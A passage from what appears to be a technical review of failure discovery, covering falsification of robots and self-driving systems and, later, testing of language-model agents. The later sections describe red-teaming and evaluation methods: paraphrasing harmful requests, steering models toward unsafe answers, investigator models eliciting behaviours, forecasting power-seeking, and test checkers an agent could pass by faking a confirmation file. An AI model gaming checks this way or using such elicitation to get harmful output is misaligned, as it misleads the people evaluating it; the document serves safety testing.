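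Another option is to search a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator or a related policy, and use the results to choose tests for the real system. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this and keep correcting the stand-in's predictions as real results arrive. They used 2,000 simulated runs to guide 30 tests of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The first ten tests were random. The robot failed a test if it strayed too far from the commanded speed. About 60% of the tests revealed failures, compared with 50% for a competing method, and 20% revealed the most severe failures, compared with none for the competing method. The experiment was repeated only twice, and failures this common are easier to find than the humanoid's.

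The benefit depends on how closely the two systems' failures match. For a car's vision system, where the correlation was about 0.5, information from the stand-in raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%. For a driving planner, where the correlation was about 0.15, it helped little.

A simulator that is itself a neural network may be a particularly poor stand-in. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which was a fall. Control policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in these simulators, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Even when given the true history, the learned simulators predicted at most 12% of the falls that occurred within the next fifth of a second. *WorldFailBench* (2026) also found substantial gaps in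 how seven learned simulators reproduced the failures of robot policies.

When the simulator does report distance from failure, a search can learn directly from the system under test. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested a commercial self-driving truck's planner, which uses rules and optimisation instead of a learned policy. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs.

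The researchers then trained two search programs, guided by how close the vehicles came to each other. After training, the first, adaptive stress testing, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. These collisions followed similar patterns. The second, a diffusion model, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each, but the errors behind them were more varied and more likely than those from adaptive stress testing. In four of the nine, braking could no longer have prevented the collision by the time the danger appeared.

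## Driving systems: joining a symbolic model to a simulator and setting aside unavoidable crashes

Many driving agents use large neural networks to turn camera images into steering and braking, and a model checker cannot explore everything such an agent might see. A simulator can run the agent, but it cannot determine which of the many possible movements of nearby cars are worth trying. VIVAS, a testing framework that came out of a European Space Agency project, uses a model checker to plan the traffic and a simulator to run the agent in it.

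### Planning traffic with a model checker

*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, applies the method to motorway driving. Its symbolic model, written for the model checker nuXmv, has three cars on a three-lane road and advances time in one-second steps. One car represents the agent. It stays in the middle lane at 5 metres per second and brakes if it would otherwise hit a car ahead. The other two can accelerate, brake and change lanes freely, within limits on speed and how often they change lanes.

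This model contains no crashes because one of its rules keeps cars in the same lane more than 7 metres apart. The researchers use it only to plan traffic, and use the simulator to see how the agent copes.

To choose which traffic to plan, the researchers divide the road into a grid of nine cells with the agent's car in the middle. A scenario specifies which cells the other two cars occupy at one moment and at some later moment. Each car can be in any of eight cells at each moment, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios. The researchers selected 144, using symmetry to leave out near-duplicates.

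A model checker normally looks for a violation of a rule, so VIVAS gives it the rule that the scenario never happens:

¬F (A ∧ X F B)

Here A and B are the two arrangements of cars, and X means "from the next step". The counterexample is a second-by-second plan for getting the cars from A to B. The model checker found 142 of the 144 plans within 1,000 seconds each, and the other two within 1,300 seconds each.

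### One trace from plan to crash

One of the 144 scenarios led to a crash as follows:

1. **Scenario.** In arrangement A, car 1 is ahead in the left lane and car 2 is level with the agent on the right. In arrangement B, both are ahead of the agent in its own lane.
2. **Plan.** The model checker starts all three cars side by side at rest, and returns a position, speed and lane for each car at every second.
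3. **Translation.** A program turns the plan into a script for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The script contains instructions such as "drive at 3 metres per second for 2.6 metres" and "change to the lane on the left". The agent gets no script, only a route to a point 200 metres ahead. The program makes 12 versions, with four kinds of weather and three starting positions for the other cars.
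4. **Simulation.** The agent in this run was Interfuser, which uses three cameras and a laser scanner, and the weather was rain at night. Car 1 pulled ahead and moved into the agent's lane. Car 2 then began to move in from the right, much closer. Interfuser had located car 1 correctly, but it judged the way forward to be safe and kept the throttle at 75% after car 2 had entered its lane. It braked only after the collision.
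5. **Mapping back.** A program converts the recorded positions into grid cells, which it lengthens by 3 metres at each end because simulated cars, unlike those in the symbolic model, have length. A monitor then finds that arrangement A occurred and arrangement B followed, so the run matched the plan. It also finds that the rule "never crash" is false.

VIVAS therefore reports a failure in the planned scenario. The same scenario caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather.

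If the traffic does not follow the plan and the agent crashes, the failure is still real in the simulator, but it occurs in a situation nobody asked for. If the agent drives safely in that traffic, the planned scenario remains untested.

### What the 1,728 runs found

Goyal and colleagues tested four agents from CARLA's public leaderboard, running each one 144 × 12 = 1,728 times. At five to ten minutes per run, testing one agent would take 6 to 12 days on one machine.

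| Agent | Runs that followed the plan | Runs with a crash | Both | Runs that missed the goal | Scenarios achieved at least once (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 816 | 253 | 81 | 229 | 90 |
| TF++ | 610 | 228 | 85 | 230 | 86 |
| LAV | 231 | 222 | 18 | 743 | 35 |
| TCP | 235 | 19 | 1 | 1,020 | 64 |

TCP had the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane, but it failed to reach its goal in 59% of runs. A tester who checked only for crashes would have ranked it first, so the second rule, "eventually reach the goal", was necessary.

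About three-quarters of the crashes (537 of 722) happened in traffic that had departed from the plan. The model checker helped produce that traffic, but the researchers did not compare VIVAS with randomly chosen traffic, so the results do not show that planning finds crashes faster.

Each part of VIVAS can miss failures in its own way:

- **The symbolic model** has two other cars, a straight road and no pedestrians. VIVAS will never generate a failure that needs a third car or a bend.
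- **The translation** tries 12 of the infinitely many versions of each plan. The scripted cars also do not react to the agent. If it drives slightly faster or slower than the model assumed, they can end up in the wrong cells, and with Interfuser 54 of the 144 scenarios never happened at all. The researchers had estimated acceleration and braking limits from the literature, but some CARLA cars braked more than three times as hard.
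- **The simulator** applies weather only to the cameras. Rain makes it harder for the agent to see but does not make the road slippery.
- **The monitor** counts only collisions with a car in front.

An inaccurate model of the agent affects which tests VIVAS generates, but it cannot cause a crash to be recorded as a pass, because the monitor checks the simulated run without using that model. This matters because nobody knows how to write a reliable symbolic model of a neural driving agent. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) also combines a logical solver with simulation and runtime monitoring, and includes a motion planner.

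VIVAS does not check whether the agent could have avoided a crash. Most crashes by Interfuser (160 of 253) and TF++ (195 of 228) came from runs in which the other cars started 4 metres behind the agent. According to Goyal and colleagues, these cars cut in at closer range, and some may have left the agent no time to respond.

### When braking is too late

Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, point out that "do not crash" is easy to write but trivial to falsify. A search only has to make a slow car cut in just ahead of a fast one. Designers learn nothing about their controller from such a crash, because no controller could have prevented it.

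The limits on cars in their paper can be used to work out when a crash becomes unavoidable. Suppose the agent is driving at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and a car moving steadily at 10 metres per second cuts in ahead of it. The agent must lose 15 metres per second before the gap closes. If it brakes at a constant rate b, the gap shrinks by

15² / (2b)

metres before the speeds match. The tested car can brake at up to about 7.9 metres per second squared in an emergency, and at about 2.9 within the limit for passenger comfort. The formula then gives a minimum gap of 14.3 metres for emergency braking and 38.2 metres for comfortable braking.

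| Gap when the other car cuts in | Braking needed (m/s²) | Can braking prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 11.3 | No |
| 20 metres | 5.6 | Yes, with hard braking |
| 50 metres | 2.3 | Yes, comfortably |

These figures assume that the agent reacts at once. A half-second delay uses up another 7.5 metres, so the minimum gap for emergency braking rises from 14.3 to 21.8 metres and the crash in the 20-metre case becomes unavoidable too. If the other car slows at 0.97 metres per second squared after cutting in, its maximum braking in the paper, the minimum gap without any delay rises to 16.3 metres.

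### Keeping only the failures that a controller could have avoided

Chou and colleagues propose calculating this boundary for all combinations of speeds and gaps, using a method from control synthesis, the automatic design of controllers that are correct by construction. They look for a controlled invariant set, a set S of safe states with this property:

for every state x in S, there is a control u such that, for every disturbance d, the next state is also in S.

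For cruise control, x consists of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, u is the agent's braking or acceleration, and d is the other car's acceleration. From any state in S, some controller can keep the car safe forever, whatever the other car does within its limits. If the controller under test starts in S and still breaks the rule, the failure was avoidable.

The researchers start many of their tests on the boundary of S, where staying safe is possible but difficult. To choose the other car's behaviour, they also solve the reverse problem, which they call the dual game. Its solution gives the states from which the other car can force a violation whatever the controller does, and the accelerations that achieve it. If the controller mistakenly lets its car enter one of those states, the other car can exploit the mistake.

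The researchers tested several simple controllers and an open-source driving package from Comma AI. In cruise control, Comma AI's software never crashed the car, but it often followed too closely. When the car ahead braked as hard as the limits allowed, the gap fell below 4 metres in 43% of tests that started on the boundary of the set and 29% of those that started inside it. Boundary starts were not always harder for the simple controllers, because a car that starts with plenty of room may speed up and then meet the slower car at a worse moment. The tests used a simplified model of the car, so the percentages do not describe the software's performance on the road.

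For comparison, the researchers ran S-TaLiRo, the robustness-guided toolkit from the gearbox tests, 100 times against the same cruise control. It found violations in 68 runs, but only 51 of these began in the controlled invariant set. The other 17 violations may have been unavoidable, even though the researchers had already excluded some obviously hopeless starting states.

The tester can treat the controller as a black box but needs equations for the car and its surroundings. The researchers' models had only three or four variables, and the set becomes difficult to compute for more complex models. The set also depends on which actions the tester allows the controller to take. Chou and colleagues allowed only comfortable braking, so their set would exclude a cut-in at 30 metres even though an emergency stop could prevent the crash.

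### Simpler filters

A tester can instead restrict the other cars. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) uses temporal logic to write rules for them, for example that a car ahead never drives backwards and obeys traffic law. It trains the other cars to make the agent fail while following those rules. The trained cars can respond to what the agent does, so under certain conditions they still cause failures after engineers modify the agent. Adaptive stress testing restricts disturbances by their probability. Neither method guarantees that the agent could have avoided the crash, because a legal and fairly common cut-in can still leave it too little time to react.

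Many researchers apply a rough braking check after the crash. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, look at the two seconds before each collision. They call the collision avoidable if at any sampled moment the car had 5 metres of room to the side, or more clear road ahead than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

metres, where v is its speed. At 60 mph this is about 57 metres, and at 48 mph about 37. When the tested car drove at 60 mph, their search produced collisions of which 40% were avoidable by this definition. At 48 mph the share was 80%. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the label as weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

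*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether cars react to an object inserted in their path, and counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 metres per second squared could prevent it. When the object was half a second ahead, collisions were unavoidable in 22% of the cases in one dataset and 28% in another, but none were unavoidable at longer times.

Checks of braking alone miss collisions that a driver could have avoided only by steering. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore treats the share of crashes that braking could have prevented as a lower bound on the share that were avoidable. Under its full definition, a crash is avoidable if some permitted way of driving would have prevented it, given the other car's recorded path.

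### AIProbe: giving the same task to a planner

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) separates avoidable from unavoidable failures without equations. Its tool, AIProbe, needs only a simulator. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks by dividing the range of each setting into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. It then gives each task to both the agent and an independent planner, which can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model or policy.

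The planner uses the distance between the current state and the goal to estimate how many actions the task needs. It then tries random sequences of that length in the simulator and backs up when one leads to a failure. If the planner completes a task that the agent fails, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner finds no solution, a breadth-first search checks whether the task is impossible, and AIProbe reports an environment error if it is.

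The five test domains were ACAS Xu; a game in which three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding; the video game Flappy Bird; a two-legged walking robot; and a grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava. None involved driving. The researchers generated 10,000 tasks at a time for each domain. They tested a standard agent and versions with deliberate defects, such as one that could not detect lava. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, leaving out the walking robot.

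| Domain | Solvable tasks | Tasks judged impossible | Errors by the standard agent | Errors by an agent with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Three agents | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

The lava results show most clearly why it matters to separate impossible tasks from solvable ones. The standard agent failed 6,815 tasks, all of them impossible. The agent that could not detect lava failed the same impossible tasks and 2,138 solvable ones. In ACAS Xu, the defective agent made fewer errors than the standard one because it flew faster and so avoided some collisions. These figures are less reliable, however, because the paper reports 54 failures for the standard agent in one comparison and 483 in another.

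Mehta and colleagues also report that AIProbe found more distinct failures than two earlier testing tools in four of the five domains. The failure counts include impossible tasks, so they do not show that AIProbe found more faults in the agents.

### When the planner fails

If the planner finds a solution, the task is possible in that simulator, but the task may also be possible if the planner runs out of time. The planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 Flappy Bird tasks, and a tester who counted those as impossible could excuse thousands of real agent errors.

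A verdict that a task is impossible can also be doubtful. In a separate test with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible. Breadth-first search, which AIProbe uses to confirm such verdicts, confirmed only 20 within the same limit, so it is unclear how firmly AIProbe had established the rest.

The planner also needs a simulator that always responds the same way to the same actions. The walking robot's simulator does not, because small rounding errors build up. The robot failed about 7,900 of its 10,000 tasks, and AIProbe could not determine whether any of these failures was the robot's fault.

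Even a correct plan can be an unfair standard for the agent, because the planner finds it by trial and error and can use information about what happens later. In the braking example, a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead causes an unavoidable crash. But a planner that has already run the scenario can start emergency braking one second before the cut-in. When the other car cuts in, the gap is then 13.9 metres and the speed difference is 7.1 metres per second, so the agent's car needs only 3.3 metres to avoid the crash. AIProbe would report an agent error, although no driver could have foreseen the cut-in. Replaying the other car's recorded path has the same weakness. The controlled invariant set avoids this problem because its definition requires one control that works for every disturbance.

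### Reinforcement learning against an earlier search method

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026), a short paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, compares two ways of controlling a hostile car. The hostile car drives ahead of several cars that use adaptive cruise control, and it succeeds if it makes two of them come dangerously close to each other while staying safe itself.

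The older method is the cross-entropy method, which here adjusts the settings of a manoeuvre template. The newer one is soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns to control throttle and steering directly from simulated laser-scanner readings. The researchers tested both in a single-lane line of cars and on a multi-lane road, with 1,000 samples in each of four repetitions.

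| Measure | Single lane: cross-entropy | Single lane: learning | Multi-lane: cross-entropy | Multi-lane: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Discrepancy (lower is more varied) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower is more varied) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Risk score (higher is more severe) | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
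| Difference from a non-hostile driver (lower is more realistic) | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

On the multi-lane road, the learned driver found 31% more failures than the cross-entropy method in the same number of simulations, and the failures were more severe. But each of its simulations took over three times as long, so the cross-entropy method found about two and a half times as many failures per second. In a single lane, the cross-entropy method found about ten times as many per second, perhaps because the template suited the task and left less for a learned driver to discover.

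The learned driver's failures were more varied by both measures in a single lane, but by only one on the multi-lane road. Chang and colleagues conclude that learning produces more realistic failures, though the evidence is weak because the difference in realism is smaller than the variation between repetitions in both settings. They also did not check whether the cars behind could have avoided the accidents.

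### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures in simulation also happen to a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran the open-source driving software Apollo in it. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running the same software.

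In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway, and walks on. They described it in Scenic, a programming language for specifying scenes and how they may vary. Three quantities varied: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they waited. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with AI components, drew values for these, ran each simulation and checked the rule

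G (distance > 2.5 metres)

The distance is measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% broke the rule. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
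| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. Simulation therefore helped identify track tests that would reveal problems, although 23 runs of one scenario are too few for a reliable success rate. The equipment also affected the choice of cases. Simulation had found another group of failures in which the pedestrian set off late, but these were harder to stage with the dummy.

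Individual runs matched much less well. One test was safe in simulation, with a closest distance of 5.85 metres, but on the track the real car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. In another test, five track runs had closest distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because staff had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To remove that source of error, the researchers measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each one five more times. They compared the car's paths with a measure that treats a metre of distance and a second of delay as equal. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units on average. This difference is too large for a guarantee about the simulated car to hold for the real one. Even repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1.1 to 3.7 units. The simulator itself always behaves the same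 way, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A search method that relies on exact replay would not work reliably here.

The track recordings also suggested why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between giving way and going ahead. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The car had braked at first and then crept forward while the dummy stood in the road, so it could have avoided this crash by staying still. The researchers did not establish whether the simulated failures had the same causes.

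The track tests took about eight people a full day, half of it spent setting up and calibrating the equipment. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so repeating all 1,294 simulated cases on the track would have taken more than 200 hours.

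## Language-model agents: searching when each run is costly and the rule is hard to state

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests to use tools and returns the results as text. Testing such an agent is seldom as simple as the pedestrian test at the California track, which varied three numbers and checked one distance. The disturbances include anything a customer might write or a web page might contain, and the agent can respond with any text and any series of tool calls.

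Testers therefore lose much of what guided the earlier searches. They can raise a wind speed slightly, but they can't adjust a sentence along a numerical scale. Even short texts have too many possible versions to try them all. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. For many rules, no ordinary program can determine whether a run broke them.

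### A booking agent with two rules

Suppose a customer asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon. The agent can search for flights, read fare rules, send messages and pay. The company that runs it has two rules:

- The agent pays only for a flight and price that the customer has approved.
- The agent does not mislead the customer about refunds.

If customers approve by pressing a button, code can check the first rule from the log of the run. In temporal logic the rule is

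G (pay → O approved)

where O means "at some earlier moment", and the approval must be for the same flight and price. A corner-case trace might run as follows. The customer approves a fare of £180, the payment page times out, the fare rises to £195, and the agent tries again and pays. Each tool call looks normal by itself. The payment breaks the rule only because the earlier approval was for a different price.

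Checking the second rule takes judgement. Suppose the airline refunds this fare only as a voucher, and the agent writes that the customer can cancel at any time for a refund. Whether that is misleading depends on what customers take "refund" to mean, and perhaps on a later message that mentions the voucher. Code can check that the agent included the airline's own wording, but not that the rest of the message is consistent with it, so a person or another language model has to read the conversation. The same is true of the first rule if the customer approves by writing "fine, the early one" instead of pressing a button.

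Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, split written rules into parts of this kind. One monitor checks where data and actions may go, another checks order and timing, and a third checks what text means. In one of their scenarios, an agent obtains protective medical marking for an evacuation flight, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft over. Each step is permissible alone, but the aircraft is carrying ammunition, which appears only in the free-text notes on the cargo list. In simulation, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through.

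Most published tests avoid rules that need a judge. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45,811 benchmark tasks and found that code could decide the outcome of 88.1% of them. The share is probably lower for the rules that companies care about, because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Checking only the final result also ignores how the agent reached it.

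### How ProbeAgent builds a test

ProbeAgent is a tool that starts from a benchmark task the agent has failed and has a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, write new tasks from it. Each new task, or probe, has four parts:

- an environment, such as a container with files and software in it;
- an instruction to the agent;
- a checker, g, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure;
- a reference solution, π*.

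ProbeAgent runs the reference solution, which must pass, and then an agent that does nothing, which must fail:

g(π*) = 1 and g(nothing) = 0

A bad test can still pass these checks. For example, the checker for the Lisbon task might only look for a file called "confirmation". The reference solution creates that file after booking, and doing nothing creates no file, so the checker correctly passes the first and fails the second. But an agent could also pass by writing the file without booking a flight. A separate session of GPT-5.6-sol therefore reads the instruction and the checker to look for such shortcuts.

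This review was necessary because, in 1,451 rounds of building, the reviewer rejected 638 candidates in addition to the 349 that failed the trial runs. The reviewer found a shortcut in 565 rounds, and in 323 rounds the checker did not test what the instruction asked for.

### Testing an explanation on sibling tasks

When an agent fails a probe, GPT-5.6-sol reads the trace and proposes what the agent did wrong, when it happened, which condition triggered the error, and what the agent should have done. For example, if an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report, GPT-5.6-sol might propose that the error was triggered by the task requiring a file after the calculation.

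Such an explanation may sound plausible but be wrong. ProbeAgent tests it by building sibling tasks, which keep the trigger and change the rest. A sibling of the spreadsheet task might require a database query, with the result saved in a different format. The same agent attempts each sibling, usually three times, and GPT-5.6-sol judges whether the same error occurred. Several occurrences in one sibling count as one.

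Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage within the budget.

| Siblings in which the error recurred | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 |
| Some, but fewer than two-thirds | Weak | 26 |
| None | Specific to the original task | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | Unverified | 25 |

About half of the 94 fully tested errors never recurred, so a developer who acted on every explanation would often fix something that matters for only one task.

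The test is much better at confirming common errors than rare ones. If the trigger causes an error in only 10% of runs, nine runs spread over three siblings have a 39% chance of not showing it and only an 18% chance of showing it in two or more siblings. A recurring error also does not prove that the proposed trigger caused it, because the procedure includes no matching tasks without the trigger. An agent that often fails to save files for some other reason would produce the same result.

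When ProbeAgent finds a new kind of failure, it builds three siblings. After three consecutive attempts to build siblings, it must return to exploring, where it picks the category with the fewest probes so far. Huang and colleagues considered the exploration bonus √(ln N / n), which the tree search for aircraft collisions used. With N = 30 probes in total and n = 2 in a category, the bonus is 1.3, while the reward is at most 1. Because tests are so few and expensive, the bonus would outweigh nearly everything the search had learned.

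### What ProbeAgent found and what it cost

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of 15 models and seven harnesses. They collected 1,244 failures in 347 environments. ProbeAgent sorted these failures into 565 groups by cause and described 536 of the groups. In one group, customer-service agents transferred a customer to a human but left out the required closing steps. In another, the agent planned a necessary tool call but never made it. Nearly two-thirds of the groups contain a single failure, so the groups are better evidence that the agents fail in many ways than that each description is a recurring pattern.

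Two people checked the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. The larger automatic check is weaker evidence because GPT-5.6-sol, which was one of the models under test, both assigned and confirmed the descriptions.

The checkers were also imperfect. In a manual audit of 20 environments, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an unclear output format, such as required spacing not specified in the instruction.

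In 18 matched runs per combination of model and harness, failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano, both in the same harness. With so few runs, the 95% interval for Kimi K3 is about 9% to 45%. The researchers had also chosen tasks that some agents failed and others passed, so these rates do not estimate how often the agents fail in everyday work.

The 936 recorded runs in the main search used 365 million input tokens, or about 390,000 per run. By the 3/N rule, showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs without a failure. At that average, those runs would use about 12 billion input tokens, and the result would apply to only one distribution of tasks and one version of the agent.

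### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Some behaviours are too rare for a search like ProbeAgent's to find but still likely to appear among millions of users. A request that has never produced a bad answer may still have some chance of producing one, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the request's elicitation probability, p. The paper measures p for a few hundred requests and uses those values to forecast the highest p among many thousands.

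Each probability is first converted to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

so that riskier requests have higher scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If one request in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and then solve for ψ at a larger n. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the invented example below. The first two columns are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

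| One request in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln p | 9.21 | 6.91 | 5.18 | 3.89 |
| has an elicitation probability of at least | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 measured requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

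Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute if the tester can see the model's output probabilities. Estimating the probability of a harmful answer in any wording requires sampling whole answers, 100 to 500 per request in the smaller experiment. This is practical for short answers, but for an agent, 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks would use about 39 billion tokens at ProbeAgent's average per run.

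The method also assumes that future requests resemble the measured ones. Its forecasts of power-seeking and similar actions came from multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular next token. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

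One approach was importance sampling, with the model's gradients showing which inputs made the token more likely. The other, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the rare output. Just before choosing a token, the model holds an internal state, a list of 512 numbers. Wu and Hilton recorded this state for n inputs and split each one into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. They then combined every a with every b and counted how often the combination would produce the token:

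estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the token) / n²

With 65,536 recorded states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in the tests, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because some rare inputs are impossible to find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, no search will find an input that produces a chosen hash. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate, because the outputs of a good hash function behave like random numbers.

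Both approaches need the model's weights. The models had only one, two or four layers. The behaviour was a single token, whereas a harmful action by an agent usually takes many tokens and several tool calls.

### Successors in 2026

Newer methods estimate the probability of whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, calculated from the average difference between activations on unsafe and safe examples. The altered model gives harmful answers more often, so importance weights correct the probability estimate, as they did for the humanoid's starting poses.

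*Iterative Unalignment* instead uses gradients to change the model's weights. As with the drone's crash, a yes-or-no event such as "the agent deleted important data" provides no useful gradient, so the tester must supply a smoother score. The ideal score would be the probability, at each moment, that the run will end in failure. At the start of the run, this is the overall failure probability, so computing it is as hard as the original problem.

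Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and redistribute computation among unfinished answers. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and four look as if they may become harmful. The program replaces those four with 50 copies, which split their total weight of 0.04 equally. It keeps only 50 of the other 96 answers, and these 50 share the remaining weight of 0.96. The model then continues all 100. Each copy that becomes harmful adds only 0.0008 to the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Poor choices about which answers to copy make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

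| Method | Access | Rarest behaviour tested against a reference | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| *Iterative Unalignment* | Weights and gradients | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing on average, for the simplest events below 1 in 10 million |
| Liu and colleagues | Internal activations, and the ability to copy unfinished answers | About 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times fewer samples |

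The large saving for *Iterative Unalignment* was measured on small models, with at most 2.6 billion weights, and on events as simple as whether a certain token appears. The researchers chose these because they could establish the true probabilities.

Liu and colleagues report average errors of a few per cent over 40 repetitions for their best settings, but the typical error in a single repetition was larger than the probability being estimated. An advantage of their method is that most versions can reuse old samples when the rule changes. After they widened the definition of a toxic story so that about six times as many stories counted, these versions had errors of 1% to 2%. Two importance-sampling methods, including the one by Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples came only from where the old rule was broken.

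Small changes in wording matter more than any of these errors, so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting the result for another. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. One paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700.

None of the three studies tested agents that use tools. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations, but it multiplies the weights of all the turns, so estimates for long runs would become unstable, as they do with long series of disturbances. Testers using the copying method would also have to copy the environment, including half-finished bookings and unread emails. They can do this if the environment runs in a container, but not if the agent is using an airline's website.

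### Investigator models

A tester who only wants an example of a failure can train a second model to find one. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats this as reinforcement learning. The second model, called the investigator, writes a prompt and receives a reward if the target model's answer contains an exact string or fits a written description. The investigator gets one prompt per attempt, so it cannot steer a long conversation or change what a tool returns.

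An unrestricted investigator may find strange prompts that no user would write. The research lab Transluce therefore trains investigators to write realistic ones, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The lab uses these investigators to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a behaviour appears. A low bound may just mean that the investigator searched badly.

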